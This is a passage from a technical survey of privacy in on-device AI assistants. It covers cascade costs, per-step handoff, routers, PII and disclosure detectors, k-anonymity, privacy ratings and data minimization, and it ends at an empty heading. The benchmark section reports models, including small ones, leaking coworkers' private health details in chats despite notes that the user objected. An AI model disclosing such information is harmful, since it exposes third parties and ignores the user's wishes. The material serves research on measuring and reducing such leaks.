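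Bouchard also tested longer chains of models. With real confidence scores, two-model cascades improved accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model at the same budget, but allowing more than two models gave no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons. Accuracy and cost alone therefore give an assistant little reason to try a local model, the device maker's server and a third-party model in turn, though their different data terms might.

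### What repeated samples cost

Semantic entropy requires k local answers to every request before the device can decide anything. Pishehvar and colleagues work out when this is cheaper than always using the large model. Let one small-model answer cost 1 unit, let one large-model answer cost γ units, and let r be the share of requests that the cascade hands off. The cascade costs k + rγ per request, and always using the large model costs γ. The cascade is therefore cheaper only if

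γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples and a handoff rate of 10%, the cascade is cheaper than sending every request to the large model only if the large model costs more than 10 / 0.9 = 11.1 times as much per call as the small one. At a handoff rate of 30%, the ratio must exceed 10 / 0.7 = 14.3, because the cascade calls the large model more often.

The GSM8K experiment failed this test. Its large model had about 12 times as many parameters as the small one, a ratio Pishehvar and colleagues use as a rough measure of relative compute. At the 56% handoff rate that gave the best accuracy, the cascade used 16.7 units of compute per problem, compared with 12 for sending every problem to the large model. With k reduced to 5, the cascade passed. It used between 9.8 and 11.6 units and was still more accurate than the large model alone, while the AUROC for local errors stayed about the same (0.865, compared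 with 0.862 in a fresh run with ten samples).

This calculation assumes that one operator pays for both models in the same currency. On a phone, the answer depends on what one counts.

- In money, ten samples are cheap. At the 350 joules per answer that *Intelligence per Watt* measured on an iPhone, they use about 0.001 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or roughly 0.03 cents at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even the cheapest flagship answer in the first section costs about a quarter of a cent, so the ratio easily exceeds 14.3.
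- In battery charge, sampling always loses. A remote answer usually takes less energy from the phone than a single local one, which puts γ below 1, while the condition requires it to exceed k.
- In exposure, sampling always wins, provided the device keeps at least some requests. Local samples reveal nothing however many the device draws, and a cascade with a 30% handoff rate discloses 30% of requests instead of all of them.

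So a cascade that fails the test on a server may still be worth running on a phone if the user values privacy more than battery life. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro lost 5% of its charge while generating 20 answers of 819 tokens each. At that rate, ten samples of the same length would use about 2.5%, and twenty requests in a day with ten samples each would use half the battery, though shorter answers would use less.

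Heat and delay add to the problem. The iPhone in that test was warm by the third answer and hot by the seventeenth, and it slowed down. Ehsani and colleagues note that this slowing can also increase total energy use. They suggest switching to a smaller local model when the phone gets hot, but that model would need its own confidence threshold. At the 36.8 seconds per answer in *Intelligence per Watt*, drawing ten samples one after another would take about six minutes. Drawing them in parallel would be quicker, but few people would wait even one minute to learn whether their phone can answer a question about painkillers.

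Local sampling doesn't save energy overall either. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) found that phones used on average three times as much energy for the same work as servers that process many requests together. At that ratio, ten local samples would use about 30 times as much energy as one server answer from a comparable model.

A device can avoid most of this computation by starting with a signal that requires little of it and drawing more samples only when that signal is inconclusive. Pishehvar and colleagues also tried replacing the samples with a lookup. They recorded how both models did on 150 problems, then judged each new problem by the results on the most similar ones. This cut the cost to 57% of always using the large model, but the AUROC for local errors fell to 0.607. Similar wording is a poor guide to difficulty. For example, a question about painkillers after a hysterectomy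 looks much the same with or without a mention of lithium, but only the version that mentions it requires knowledge of the drug interaction.

### Handing off one step at a time

An assistant that acts in the user's apps makes many decisions for a single request. For the leave email, it might check the calendar, find the manager's address, write a draft and send it. Perhaps only one of those steps is too hard for the local model.

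Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested a system called StepGate that decides at each step of a task whether to use the remote model. The local model first proposes an action, such as a calendar search with particular dates. A small classifier then estimates the chance that the action is wrong, using token probabilities, agreement between samples, missing or badly formed fields, earlier errors and how much damage the action could do. If the risk is high enough, the remote model takes over for that step only.

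The main test, from October 2026, used 100 scripted tasks involving calendars, email, files and search. The tasks averaged about four steps each. The local model had 1.5 billion parameters and the remote model had 7 billion.

| Method | Tasks completed | Actions chosen by the remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 48% | 0% |
| One decision at the start of each task | 57% | 30% |
| Random steps | 60% | 30% |
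| Agreement between five samples | 66% | 38% |
| StepGate | 69% | 30% |
| Remote model only | 82% | 100% |

StepGate closed 21 points of the 34-point gap between the local and remote models while keeping 70% of actions on the device. Its advantage over deciding once at the start was statistically significant, but its 9-point lead over handing off randomly chosen steps was not. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for deciding at each step than for StepGate's method of choosing which steps to hand off.

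The benefit shrank as the local model improved. In a separate test of 52 single actions with a target of 30% handoffs, StepGate raised success from 55.8% to 73.1% for a local model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 67.3% to 82.7% for one with 1.5 billion. For a local model with 3 billion parameters, success rose only from 88.5% to 90.4%, a difference of one task. That model had little room to improve through handoffs because the remote model alone reached only 92.3%.

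Handoffs may still be necessary as phones improve, because the remote model in these tests was small enough to run on a laptop, whereas real assistants can use far larger models, which are also improving. The value of a handoff depends on how much better the remote model is at the task. When the difference is small, the device can answer the request itself and avoid disclosing it to the remote model, with almost no loss in quality.

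### Routers that follow the topic

Routers that choose in advance also often respond to the subject of a request rather than its difficulty. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three open routers from the RouteLLM project and two commercial ones from Amazon. Many of the test requests were easy enough for the weaker model to answer as well as the stronger one. One of the open routers still sent every one-step arithmetic problem, simple coding exercise and simple translation to GPT-4o. Amazon's routers sent fewer of the easy coding problems to the stronger model, but still sent it 64% and 70% of the simple arithmetic.

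Small changes in wording could reverse the decision. When Kassem and colleagues added math or coding keywords to requests about writing, science or role-play that had gone to the weaker model, an average of 98% switched to the stronger one. If a user added "and calculate how many working days that is" to the leave request, an assistant with such a router might send the hospital's name to a remote model even though the phone could do the calculation.

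Kassem and colleagues also tested 200 real chatbot requests containing PII (personally identifiable information, such as names and account numbers). They describe the results as balanced, with a slight preference for the stronger model, and report no privacy concern. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, instead reads their chart as showing that 146 of the 200 requests went to the stronger model, including 33 of the 50 about healthcare. If the stronger model were the remote one, a phone with this router would send out almost three-quarters of these private requests. The experiment shows that private details did little to keep a request away from the stronger model, but not that they caused the routing, because it included no matching requests without them.

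Newer commercial routers seem to do the same. Chen cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which most of the six commercial routers sent nearly all the questions from any one benchmark to a single model, largely regardless of difficulty.

Even a perfect estimate of the local model's capability would not measure how much private information a request exposes, and neither does Apple's test of computing power. Younesi includes a privacy penalty in the formula that StepGate aims to minimize, but suggests measuring exposure by the number of tokens sent, which would rate a long recipe as a greater exposure than a one-line question about lithium.

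## Judging whether a request is sensitive

Before an assistant can weigh the privacy risk of sending a request to a remote model, it has to recognize that the request contains private information. Software on the device can find card numbers and email addresses with few false alarms. It is less reliable at detecting when a user reveals something personal without naming anyone. Judging whether it is appropriate to share the information with a given recipient for a given purpose is harder still, and small models often get it wrong.

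| Task | Leave request | Medicine question |
|---|---|---|
| Find identifiers | Perhaps the hospital's name | Nothing to find |
| Recognize personal disclosures | An operation and three weeks' absence | An operation and a drug for bipolar disorder |
| Judge whether the disclosure suits its recipient and purpose | Suits the manager, but not a remote model | Suits a remote model |

An assistant that only looks for identifiers would treat the medicine question as harmless, because it contains no name, number or address.

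### Finding identifiers

Older detection tools look for patterns, such as sixteen digits in a row. *REDACT* (2026) tested one of them, Presidio, against newer language models. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But those two models run in the cloud, so using them to check a request would mean sending it off the device.

Small trained detectors do much better than patterns. OpenAI (2026) released one in April called Privacy Filter, which can run on a laptop or in a web browser. It reads the whole text at once and marks each token as belonging to one of eight kinds of identifier or to none. Its F1 score on a standard set of synthetic texts was 0.96. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real items that the detector finds:

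F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a set of medical and legal questions, the detector's precision was only 0.414 and its recall 0.795, for an F1 of 0.545. The score is low partly because the test counts only details about the person asking. Further training on a tenth of that set's training examples raised F1 to 0.962. In an outside evaluation on 32 datasets, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.46 on the same medical and legal questions and 0.60 on customer-support text. The detector did best on identifiers with a regular structure.

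Privacy Filter also depends heavily on nearby words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% without one. None of its eight categories covers an operation, a diagnosis or a drug. It might mark St Anne's Hospital as a private location but would probably leave the medicine question unmarked.

A phone also needs a detector that rarely flags ordinary text. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) presents one for 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as passport and bank account numbers. It has 141 million parameters and needed about a third of a gigabyte of memory on a workstation graphics card, so it should fit on a phone. For each kind, Hsu and Berlin chose a threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations.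 At those thresholds, it caught between 85% and nearly 100% of the identifiers in two test sets, depending on the kind.

Those recall figures depend on who labeled the test data. The detector found 92% of social security numbers in one test set when measured against Hsu and Berlin's labels, but the same output scored 24% against the labels that came with the data. The original labels included many strings that nothing in the text identified, such as "YV9022888", which was marked as a passport number in a sentence that only reminded someone to bring it. Recall also varied by language. Where both sets of labels agreed, the detector found virtually every card, social security and tax number in English but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

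### When ordinary facts identify someone

A quasi-identifier is a trait that identifies nobody by itself but can do so in combination with others, such as a job, a town or an age. Researchers measure the risk with k-anonymity. A database is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other records. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, adapt the idea to a single piece of text. For them, k is the expected number of people who fit everything the text reveals:

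k = n × p

Here n is the size of a population and p is the share of it that has all the traits. Suppose the person who wrote both sample requests has also told the assistant that she teaches at a secondary school in a city of 500,000. The calculation below uses invented shares.

1. If 1% of the city's residents teach at secondary schools, 5,000 people fit.
2. If 60% of those teachers are women, 3,000 fit.
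3. If 0.5% of those women have a hysterectomy this year, 15 fit.
4. If 0.5% of those 15 take lithium, 0.075 fit.

A result far below 1 means that most cities like this one would have nobody who fits, so a user who does fit is almost certainly the only one, even if they never gave a name.

Each share must be a share of the group left by the previous step. Multiplying 5,000 teachers by the share of women in the whole city (50%) and the share of all residents who have a hysterectomy (0.25%) would give about 6 people instead of 15. The 0.25% is low mainly because it is a share of all residents, including men, whom the previous step already removed. Language models make similar mistakes. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o3-mini used 10% as the share of people with social anxiety, although the writer had also mentioned being autistic, which raises the figure to about 50%.

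Their method, BRANCH, has a model put the traits in order, decide which depend on which, estimate each share and multiply the shares together. With o3-mini, 73% of the estimates were within a factor of five of the human annotators' value, compared with 59% when the same model reasoned without this structure. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, reached 57%. The researchers gave every model a list of the personal facts in each text, so these results don't include errors in finding those facts.

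Sensitive disclosures are hard to detect. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, tested cloud models on 50 synthetic posts in which people had marked the disclosures. GPT-5-mini did best, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 79%, so about a third of what it flagged was wrong and it missed about a fifth of the real disclosures. Optimizing its instructions raised its F1 score only from 70.7 to 72.5. An assistant that used this detector would also have to send the request to OpenAI before knowing whether it was safe to share.

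Li and colleagues then estimated k with a simplified version of BRANCH. They warn that their estimates aren't calibrated against real population statistics, because every share comes from what GPT-5-mini learned in training. They checked that k fell as the number of identifiers in a request rose, but point out that this follows from how they calculate it. When the model lacks the information to make an estimate, the program uses a population of 400 million English speakers. A request the model can't assess therefore looks untraceable, so an assistant should treat such a result as unknown, not as safe.

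Even an accurate k only partly shows whether a request is sensitive. Zheng and colleagues note that k = 1 means that someone who already knew those facts about the writer, such as a colleague, could identify them, not that anyone on the internet could. For a handoff, k matters most when the operator doesn't know who is asking, as when someone uses Siri's ChatGPT extension without an account. Once the user signs in, the operator can link the request to the account, no matter how many other people fit the description.

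A high k doesn't make information harmless either. If 0.5% of people in the invented city take lithium, 2,500 people share that fact, and many of them would still not want a technology company to know it.

### People disagree about what is private

An assistant could instead try to predict how private people would consider a request. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) tested how well language models do this. They took 250 texts from ten datasets, including emails, medical questions, mental-health posts and restaurant reviews. Thirteen models and 677 people rated them from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Each person rated 20 texts, which gave each text about 55 human ratings.

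They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random ratings. Across all raters it was 0.39, so they disagreed about 61% as much as they would have by chance. The average for pairs of raters was higher, at 0.54. The larger models agreed closely with the average human rating of each text, but much less with individual raters.

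A model can predict a group's average rating correctly and still be wrong about every person in it. Suppose half of a group rates the medicine question 1 because it doesn't say who is asking, and the other half rates it 5 because it reveals a psychiatric drug. A model that predicts 3 matches the average exactly but is two points off for everyone. An assistant that acts on that 3 will either annoy the first half with warnings or expose information the second half considers sensitive, depending on where its maker sets the threshold.

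People in the survey reasoned in these different ways. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Another went mostly by topic and considered mental health more private than reviews. Knowing a user's age or region would not help much, because people in the same group disagreed about as much as respondents overall. Alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.41 within age groups and from 0.31 to 0.49 within continents. To do better, an assistant would have to learn what its own user objects to.

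The smallest chat models could not predict the average rating. Agreement between the two models with 1 billion parameters was only 0.13. One rated tweets 3.2 on average, while people rated them 1.6, and the other produced no usable rating for any of the medical questions. A phone using such a model to judge the medicine question might get no usable rating.

Training a small model for this one task solves most of that problem. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, had a model with 675 billion parameters rate about 200,000 texts, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its ratings. They tested the classifiers on the 250 texts from the earlier survey:

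| Rater | Agreement with the average person | Average agreement with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 17 million parameters | 0.708 | 0.498 |
| Classifier, 150 million parameters | 0.737 | 0.514 |
| General chat model, 7 billion parameters | 0.563 | 0.409 |
| Large model that supplied the training ratings | 0.716 | 0.502 |
| Another person | – | 0.54 |

A phone could easily run the 17-million-parameter classifier, which rates texts almost as well as a model about 40,000 times its size. None of the models matched individuals' ratings more closely than people match one another's, and a larger model is unlikely to do so because people disagree on the ratings.

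These ratings also don't fully match the handoff decision. The people in the survey were judging strangers' writing, and the top of the scale described text that should clearly not be made public. A person might feel very differently about sending a question about lithium to one company than about publishing it. Loiseau and colleagues leave audience and purpose to future work.

### Whether the recipient should have it

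Small models can do well when a test directly asks them whether a disclosure is appropriate. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) includes such a test, based on contextual integrity. InternVL3.5-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, judged 97.8% of short descriptions correctly. It scored 95.1% on longer stories in which withholding information could interfere with a task. It beat GPT-4o on both. In the stories, GPT-4o approved only 70% of the appropriate disclosures. A larger InternVL model approved 95% of them, but 14% of its approvals were wrong.

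Models do much worse when they have to write something without revealing private information. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 562 synthetic group chats between coworkers. The model speaks for one employee and has notes from that employee's earlier private conversations. In one chat, a colleague asks who can take the weekend shift, and the notes explain that an employee named Daniel finds weekends hard because of a health condition. The model can say that Daniel would prefer weekdays, but mentioning his health counts as a leak.

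An assistant faces a similar situation when it drafts the leave email from old messages or attaches them to a handoff. The table gives the share of answers that leaked information. In the first two columns of results, the model also had a note that the user didn't want to share the information with the people concerned. In the last column, the model had instructions to work through the privacy question in steps before answering, a method called PrivacyChecker.

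| Model | One recipient, with note | Group, with note | Group, no note | Group, with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1% | 59.3% | 58.2% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6% | 70.4% | 69.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% | 64.5% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% | 39.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% | 49.0% | 12.9% |

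Qwen3 4B, the only model in the table that would fit comfortably on most phones, leaked in more than half of the chats with a single recipient, even though its instructions included the user's objection. PrivacyChecker helped every model but made the answers less useful. The share of answers that drew on the user's preferences fell from 70% to 53% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

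The leak rates may be somewhat higher or lower than in real use, because one language model wrote the chats and another judged the answers. When the instructions contained no note, the judge also counted any disclosure of the private information as a leak, though some employees might not have minded. These problems are unlikely to explain the gap between small and large models, because it is so wide.

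Stating the right norm does not reliably predict acting on it. *Privacy in Action* (2025), which introduced PrivacyChecker, cites earlier benchmarks in which models recognized information as private and then included it in what they wrote. Ruzzetti and colleagues looked for the same gap by asking the models four questions about 200 of their chats:

1. Who is taking part in the conversation?
2. Who already knows the private information?
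3. Should a particular person learn it?
4. Should the whole group learn it?

Each leak was attributed to the first question that the model got wrong. The Llama models mostly failed to keep track of who was in the chat, while the Qwen models more often misjudged what a particular person should learn. Most leaks from the frontier models either came with a wrong answer about the group or happened even though the model had answered all four questions correctly.

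So leaking despite judging correctly is mainly a problem for the strongest models, while the small ones often misjudge. But the analysis covers only chats in which a leak occurred, so it doesn't show how often a model that answers all four questions correctly goes on to leak.

For a handoff, an assistant can avoid part of this gap by using one model to judge whether a disclosure is appropriate and ordinary software to block the request if it isn't. The model then can't state the norm and ignore it. But the judgment still has to be right, and models scored high on *MPCI-Bench* when they were given descriptions of who would receive what. In a real request, the assistant has to work that out from a few words and a collection of old messages.

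### How many warnings would be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false warnings if few requests are sensitive. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 50 are sensitive. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would produce 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not sensitive | 95 | 855 | 950 |
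| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 45 of the 50 sensitive requests but also flags 95 ordinary ones. Only 32% of its 140 flags are therefore correct, even though it classifies about 90% of all requests correctly. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 19 times as many ordinary requests as sensitive ones.

The proportion depends on what people ask. In the texts Loiseau and colleagues collected, the large model rated 2% of tweets, 34% of emails and 45% of medical questions as at least somewhat private. If 450 of the 1,000 requests were sensitive, the same detector would raise 460 flags, of which 405 (88%) would be right. A detector that seems excellent in a health app could therefore seem tiresome in a general assistant.

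A lower false-alarm rate would make the detector's flags much more reliable. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests instead of 10%, it would raise about 10 false flags, and 45 of its roughly 55 flags would be right. Hsu and Berlin reached false-alarm rates of that order for structured identifiers. Doing so looks much harder for disclosures without identifiers, since a third of GPT-5-mini's flags were wrong even in posts written to contain disclosures.

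Makers can also choose which kind of error to accept. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested detectors that remind users when an AI agent's message reveals something sensitive. On 2,250 messages, GPT-5.5 caught 98.1% of the disclosures, but 22% of its reminders were needless. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open model, caught 95.8%, and 10% of its reminders were needless. The paper doesn't conclude that GPT-5.5's result is safer, because little is known about how people react to too many reminders. It suggests that a model like DeepSeek's could run locally, though DeepSeek V4 Flash itself is probably far too large for a phone.

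### Asking the user or keeping the request local

One reply is that the assistant doesn't have to judge every request correctly, because when it is unsure, it can ask the user or answer on the device.

Asking could be worthwhile even if most warnings are false. Suppose the attention each prompt takes is worth 10 cents to the user, and stopping an unwanted disclosure is worth $5. The 140 prompts in the illustrative example would then take $14 worth of attention and could prevent up to $225 of harm. Under the first section's rule, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that a request is sensitive, multiplied by the harm that asking would prevent, exceeds I. Here I is 10 cents, so any chance above 2% is enough.

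The calculation assumes that the user reads every prompt with equal care. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would see about three prompts, two of them needless, and consent fatigue could keep them from reading the useful one carefully. Asking still has an advantage over any classifier because users can apply their own idea of privacy instead of the average person's.

Keeping uncertain requests on the device takes none of the user's attention and discloses nothing, but the answers may be worse. Worse answers matter little for the leave email. For medical questions, the 19-point gap in Huang and colleagues' test would mean about 19 more wrong answers for every 100 questions kept on the device.

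The assistant could therefore keep an uncertain request on the device when the local model's answer looks sound, and ask the user only when it doesn't. It would then ask about the medicine question but not the leave request.

Both options require the assistant to detect its own uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that this is possible for k, though they ran BRANCH five times on each text with GPT-4o, a large cloud model. When the five estimates were close together, their average was within a factor of five of the right value 86% of the time, compared with 49% when they were far apart.

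Neither option helps when the detector is confident but wrong. The 5 missed requests in the example may look ordinary, such as "Tell my manager it's the same as last spring", where the old messages the assistant attaches reveal the operation. The assistant would send such a request without asking.

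## How much the remote model needs to know

A detector can mark "hysterectomy", "lithium" and "St Anne's Hospital" as sensitive, but that doesn't determine which of them the remote model needs. The legal principle of data minimization addresses this question. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the organization's purpose in processing it. The UK has the same rule, and its regulator, the ICO, tells organizations to identify the minimum amount of personal data that fulfils their purpose and to hold no more. The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit. If a user who takes lithium asks about painkillers, a request that omits the lithium would disclose too little for a safe answer.

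Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)* points out that the law sets no fixed limit on the amount of data, and that what is necessary depends on the purpose. A clinic can apply this to a booking form by checking each field against that purpose. A free-form request has no fields, and the user may state the purpose only loosely. "Necessary" could then mean that without a detail the model can't answer at all, that its answer would be worse, or that its answer would fall below some acceptable standard. For the leave email, the model needs almost no details to produce an answer, since it can write a template with blanks, but the answer would probably be worse without the dates.

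### A definition that a program can test

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turn the principle into an optimization problem. They divide out the sensitive words and phrases in a request, called spans, and allow three actions for each one: keep it, generalize it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it. The aim is to

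maximize Priv(τ(x, a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x, a)), a)) ≥ γ

Here x is the request, a is the list of actions, τ(x, a) is the edited request, and F is the remote model. R restores the original details in the model's answer, which the device can do because it knows what it removed. Priv measures privacy, Util measures usefulness, and γ is the lowest usefulness the user will accept. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used the second meaning of "necessary", which required the answer to be as good as the answer to the full request.

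The program replaces each removed span with a label such as "NAME1", so the request still shows that a name was there, and the remote model can use the label in its answer. This is much less damaging than deleting the words, but slightly less private.

### The search on the leave request

A detector might mark "three weeks", "2 March", "hysterectomy" and "St Anne's Hospital" in the leave request. With three actions for each of these four spans, there are 81 possible versions. Zhou and colleagues use a two-stage search to avoid testing most of them. The outcomes below are hypothetical.

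In the first stage, the program changes one span at a time and keeps the other three. Suppose the remote model's draft for the full request says the user will be back on 23 March.

| Span | If removed | If generalized | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| three weeks | Fails, because the draft can't give a return date | Fails ("a few weeks") | Always keep |
| 2 March | Fails for the same reason | Fails ("early March") | Always keep |
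| hysterectomy | Passes | Passes ("an operation") | Try removing |
| St Anne's Hospital | Passes | Passes ("a hospital") | Try removing |

That leaves two spans and nine versions for the second stage, which works through them from the most private to the least.

1. The program removes both the operation and the hospital. Suppose the draft that comes back is vague and never mentions medical leave, so it fails.
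2. The program makes two new versions, each one step less strict. One says "an operation" and hides the hospital. The other hides the operation and says "a hospital".
3. A separate model, the comparator, judges which of the two is more private. Suppose it picks the one with "a hospital".
4. The draft for that version does mention medical leave, so it passes and the search stops.

If that draft had also failed, the program would have kept relaxing one span at a time. If no version passes, it returns the original request.

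The comparator is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained on 4,840 pairs of edited requests labeled by OpenAI's o3. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 150 other pairs, each rated by at least five people. It matched people's judgment on 71% of all 150 pairs and on 89% of the 73 pairs where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed, which implies that it matched on only about 54% of the other 77. Every version still has to pass the usefulness test, so a bad choice by the comparator can't spoil the answer, but the search may settle on a less private version than it could have found.

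### What nine models could do without

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 533 prompts. Of these, 315 were open-ended messages from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. The other 218 were multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medicine) and CaseHOLD (law). GPT-4o found the spans, wrote the generalized wording and judged whether the open-ended answers were still good enough. On multiple-choice questions, a model passed if it picked the correct option five times in a row. The table shows six of the nine models.

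| Remote model | Open-ended: removed | Generalized | Kept | Multiple-choice: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

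The larger models could generally do without more of the details, which helps with handoffs because the remote model is usually the large one. Zhou and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible cause is that a very small model's answers change with any change in wording, so it fails the test even when the missing detail didn't matter.

Locations, dates and times were harder to remove than the names of organizations. In the ShareGPT prompts, the search for GPT-5 removed 96% of organization names (including hospitals), but only 78% of dates and times and 69% of locations. A model can write a letter with the hospital's name left out, but planning a trip requires the destination.

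Many of the removals a phone maker uses for one remote model should also work for similar models. On ShareGPT, 85% of the spans removed for either GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 were removed for both. Choosing the same numbers of spans at random would give an overlap of about 69%, because the search removes most spans for both models.

An assistant cannot always remove everything, though. The open-ended prompts contained about six spans each. If each span independently had an 85.7% chance of being removable, all six would be removable in about 40% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing every detected span often made the answer worse.

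### Guessing what was removed

Minimization would achieve little if the remote model could work out the missing details. Zhou and colleagues gave minimized prompts to two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and asked them to guess the original words. Depending on the dataset, the models recovered 3% to 8% of removed spans and 6% to 15% of generalized ones. In a second test, the models guessed particular kinds of information. In the WildChat prompts, their first guess at a name was right 90% of the time before minimization and never afterwards. For occupations, the rate fell from 85% to 8%. GPT-5 also recovered little from the prompts the search minimized for it.

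In these attacks, a guess succeeded only if it matched the original words. But someone who reads that the user is having "HEALTH1 at a hospital" can conclude that the user needs treatment without guessing "hysterectomy". Context can also reveal who is writing. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight privacy techniques, reports leaks in 43.6% of cases where the context implied a person's identity, compared with 0.6% for ordinary PII under its best practical combination.

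The attackers also saw only one message at a time, whereas an operator may hold a whole conversation. *PlanTwin* (2026) notes that redaction tools typically treat each request separately and don't track what the user has disclosed over several turns. For example, if both sample requests go to the same account, the medicine question discloses the hysterectomy that the device removed from the leave request.

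### Predicting the minimum

An assistant needs to know what to remove before it sends anything. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked the models to choose an action for every span without a search. The table compares these predictions with the search results for the same model on ShareGPT.

| Model | Predicted: removed | Predicted: generalized | Predicted: kept | Search: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
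| GPT-5 | 13.8% | 55.7% | 30.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.7% | 47.5% | 0.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2% | 54.2% | 44.6% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 62.9% |

The models mostly generalized details that they could have removed, and so shared too much. Qwen2.5-7B generalized 171 of 172 names, although the search could remove 129 of them. On the leave request, such a model might send "a gynecological operation at a private hospital" when two labels would have been enough. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the easiest of the nine to run on a phone, couldn't produce usable predictions.

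Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to identify the information they need. They also argue that the preference for generalizing comes from the models, not the instructions, because it persisted when the instructions changed. Their results support this for Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-7B, but only partly for GPT-5. The original instructions told models to prefer stronger protection only if quality was unchanged. Without that clause, GPT-5's removals rose from 54.6% to 82.8% on MedQA, but only from 13.8% to 18.9% on ShareGPT. Better instructions might therefore help with some requests, though this change made little difference to everyday ones.

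Some predictions were more private than the search result and still led to a good answer, especially on open-ended prompts. The search doesn't always find the true minimum, so models may need less information than its results suggest.

### Limits of the result

The search can't protect a live request, because the remote model has to answer the full request first to provide a standard for comparison. In the leave example, the operator would receive the full request, eight versions from the first stage and two from the second. Zhou and colleagues propose using the search results to train separate small predictors for each remote model, which would run on the device.

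A device could instead run the search privately, using its local model in place of the remote one. The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that this would remove fewer details than a search with GPT-5, but far more than either model's predictions would. At the iPhone speed that *Intelligence per Watt* measured, however, eleven drafts would take almost seven minutes. The local model might also accept a version that lacks a detail the remote model would have used well.

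The open-ended results depend on GPT-4o's judgment of usefulness, but human judgments broadly agreed with it. In a separate test, 90 people compared answers to full and minimized prompts. They preferred the answer to the full prompt 32.6% of the time, preferred the answer to the minimized prompt 30.5% of the time, and saw no difference in the remaining cases. When Zhou and colleagues let the usefulness score fall by one point out of ten, the preferences shifted to 42.5% and 26.6%. The test is good evidence for everyday requests but weaker evidence for specialized ones, since an ordinary reader might not notice that advice about painkillers omits a drug interaction.

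The multiple-choice results probably understate what a model needs. For GPT-5, the search removed 95.4% of the health details in the MedQA questions, but the answer options give a model clues that a real patient's question doesn't. Zhou and colleagues also kept only questions that all nine models had answered correctly, including the one with half a billion parameters, so the questions may have been easy. The models may also have seen some of them in training.

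The open-ended prompts included only 55 health details, too few to show much about medical requests. For the medicine question, the search would probably keep "lithium", because even "a mood stabilizer" could mean a drug that interacts differently with ibuprofen. It might generalize "hysterectomy" to "abdominal surgery". This would count as a partial success by number of spans, but the request would still disclose its most sensitive detail.

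All nine models are now old. If the trend with model size continues, newer remote models may need even fewer details and may also be better at predicting which details they need.

### Later work on predicting what is necessary

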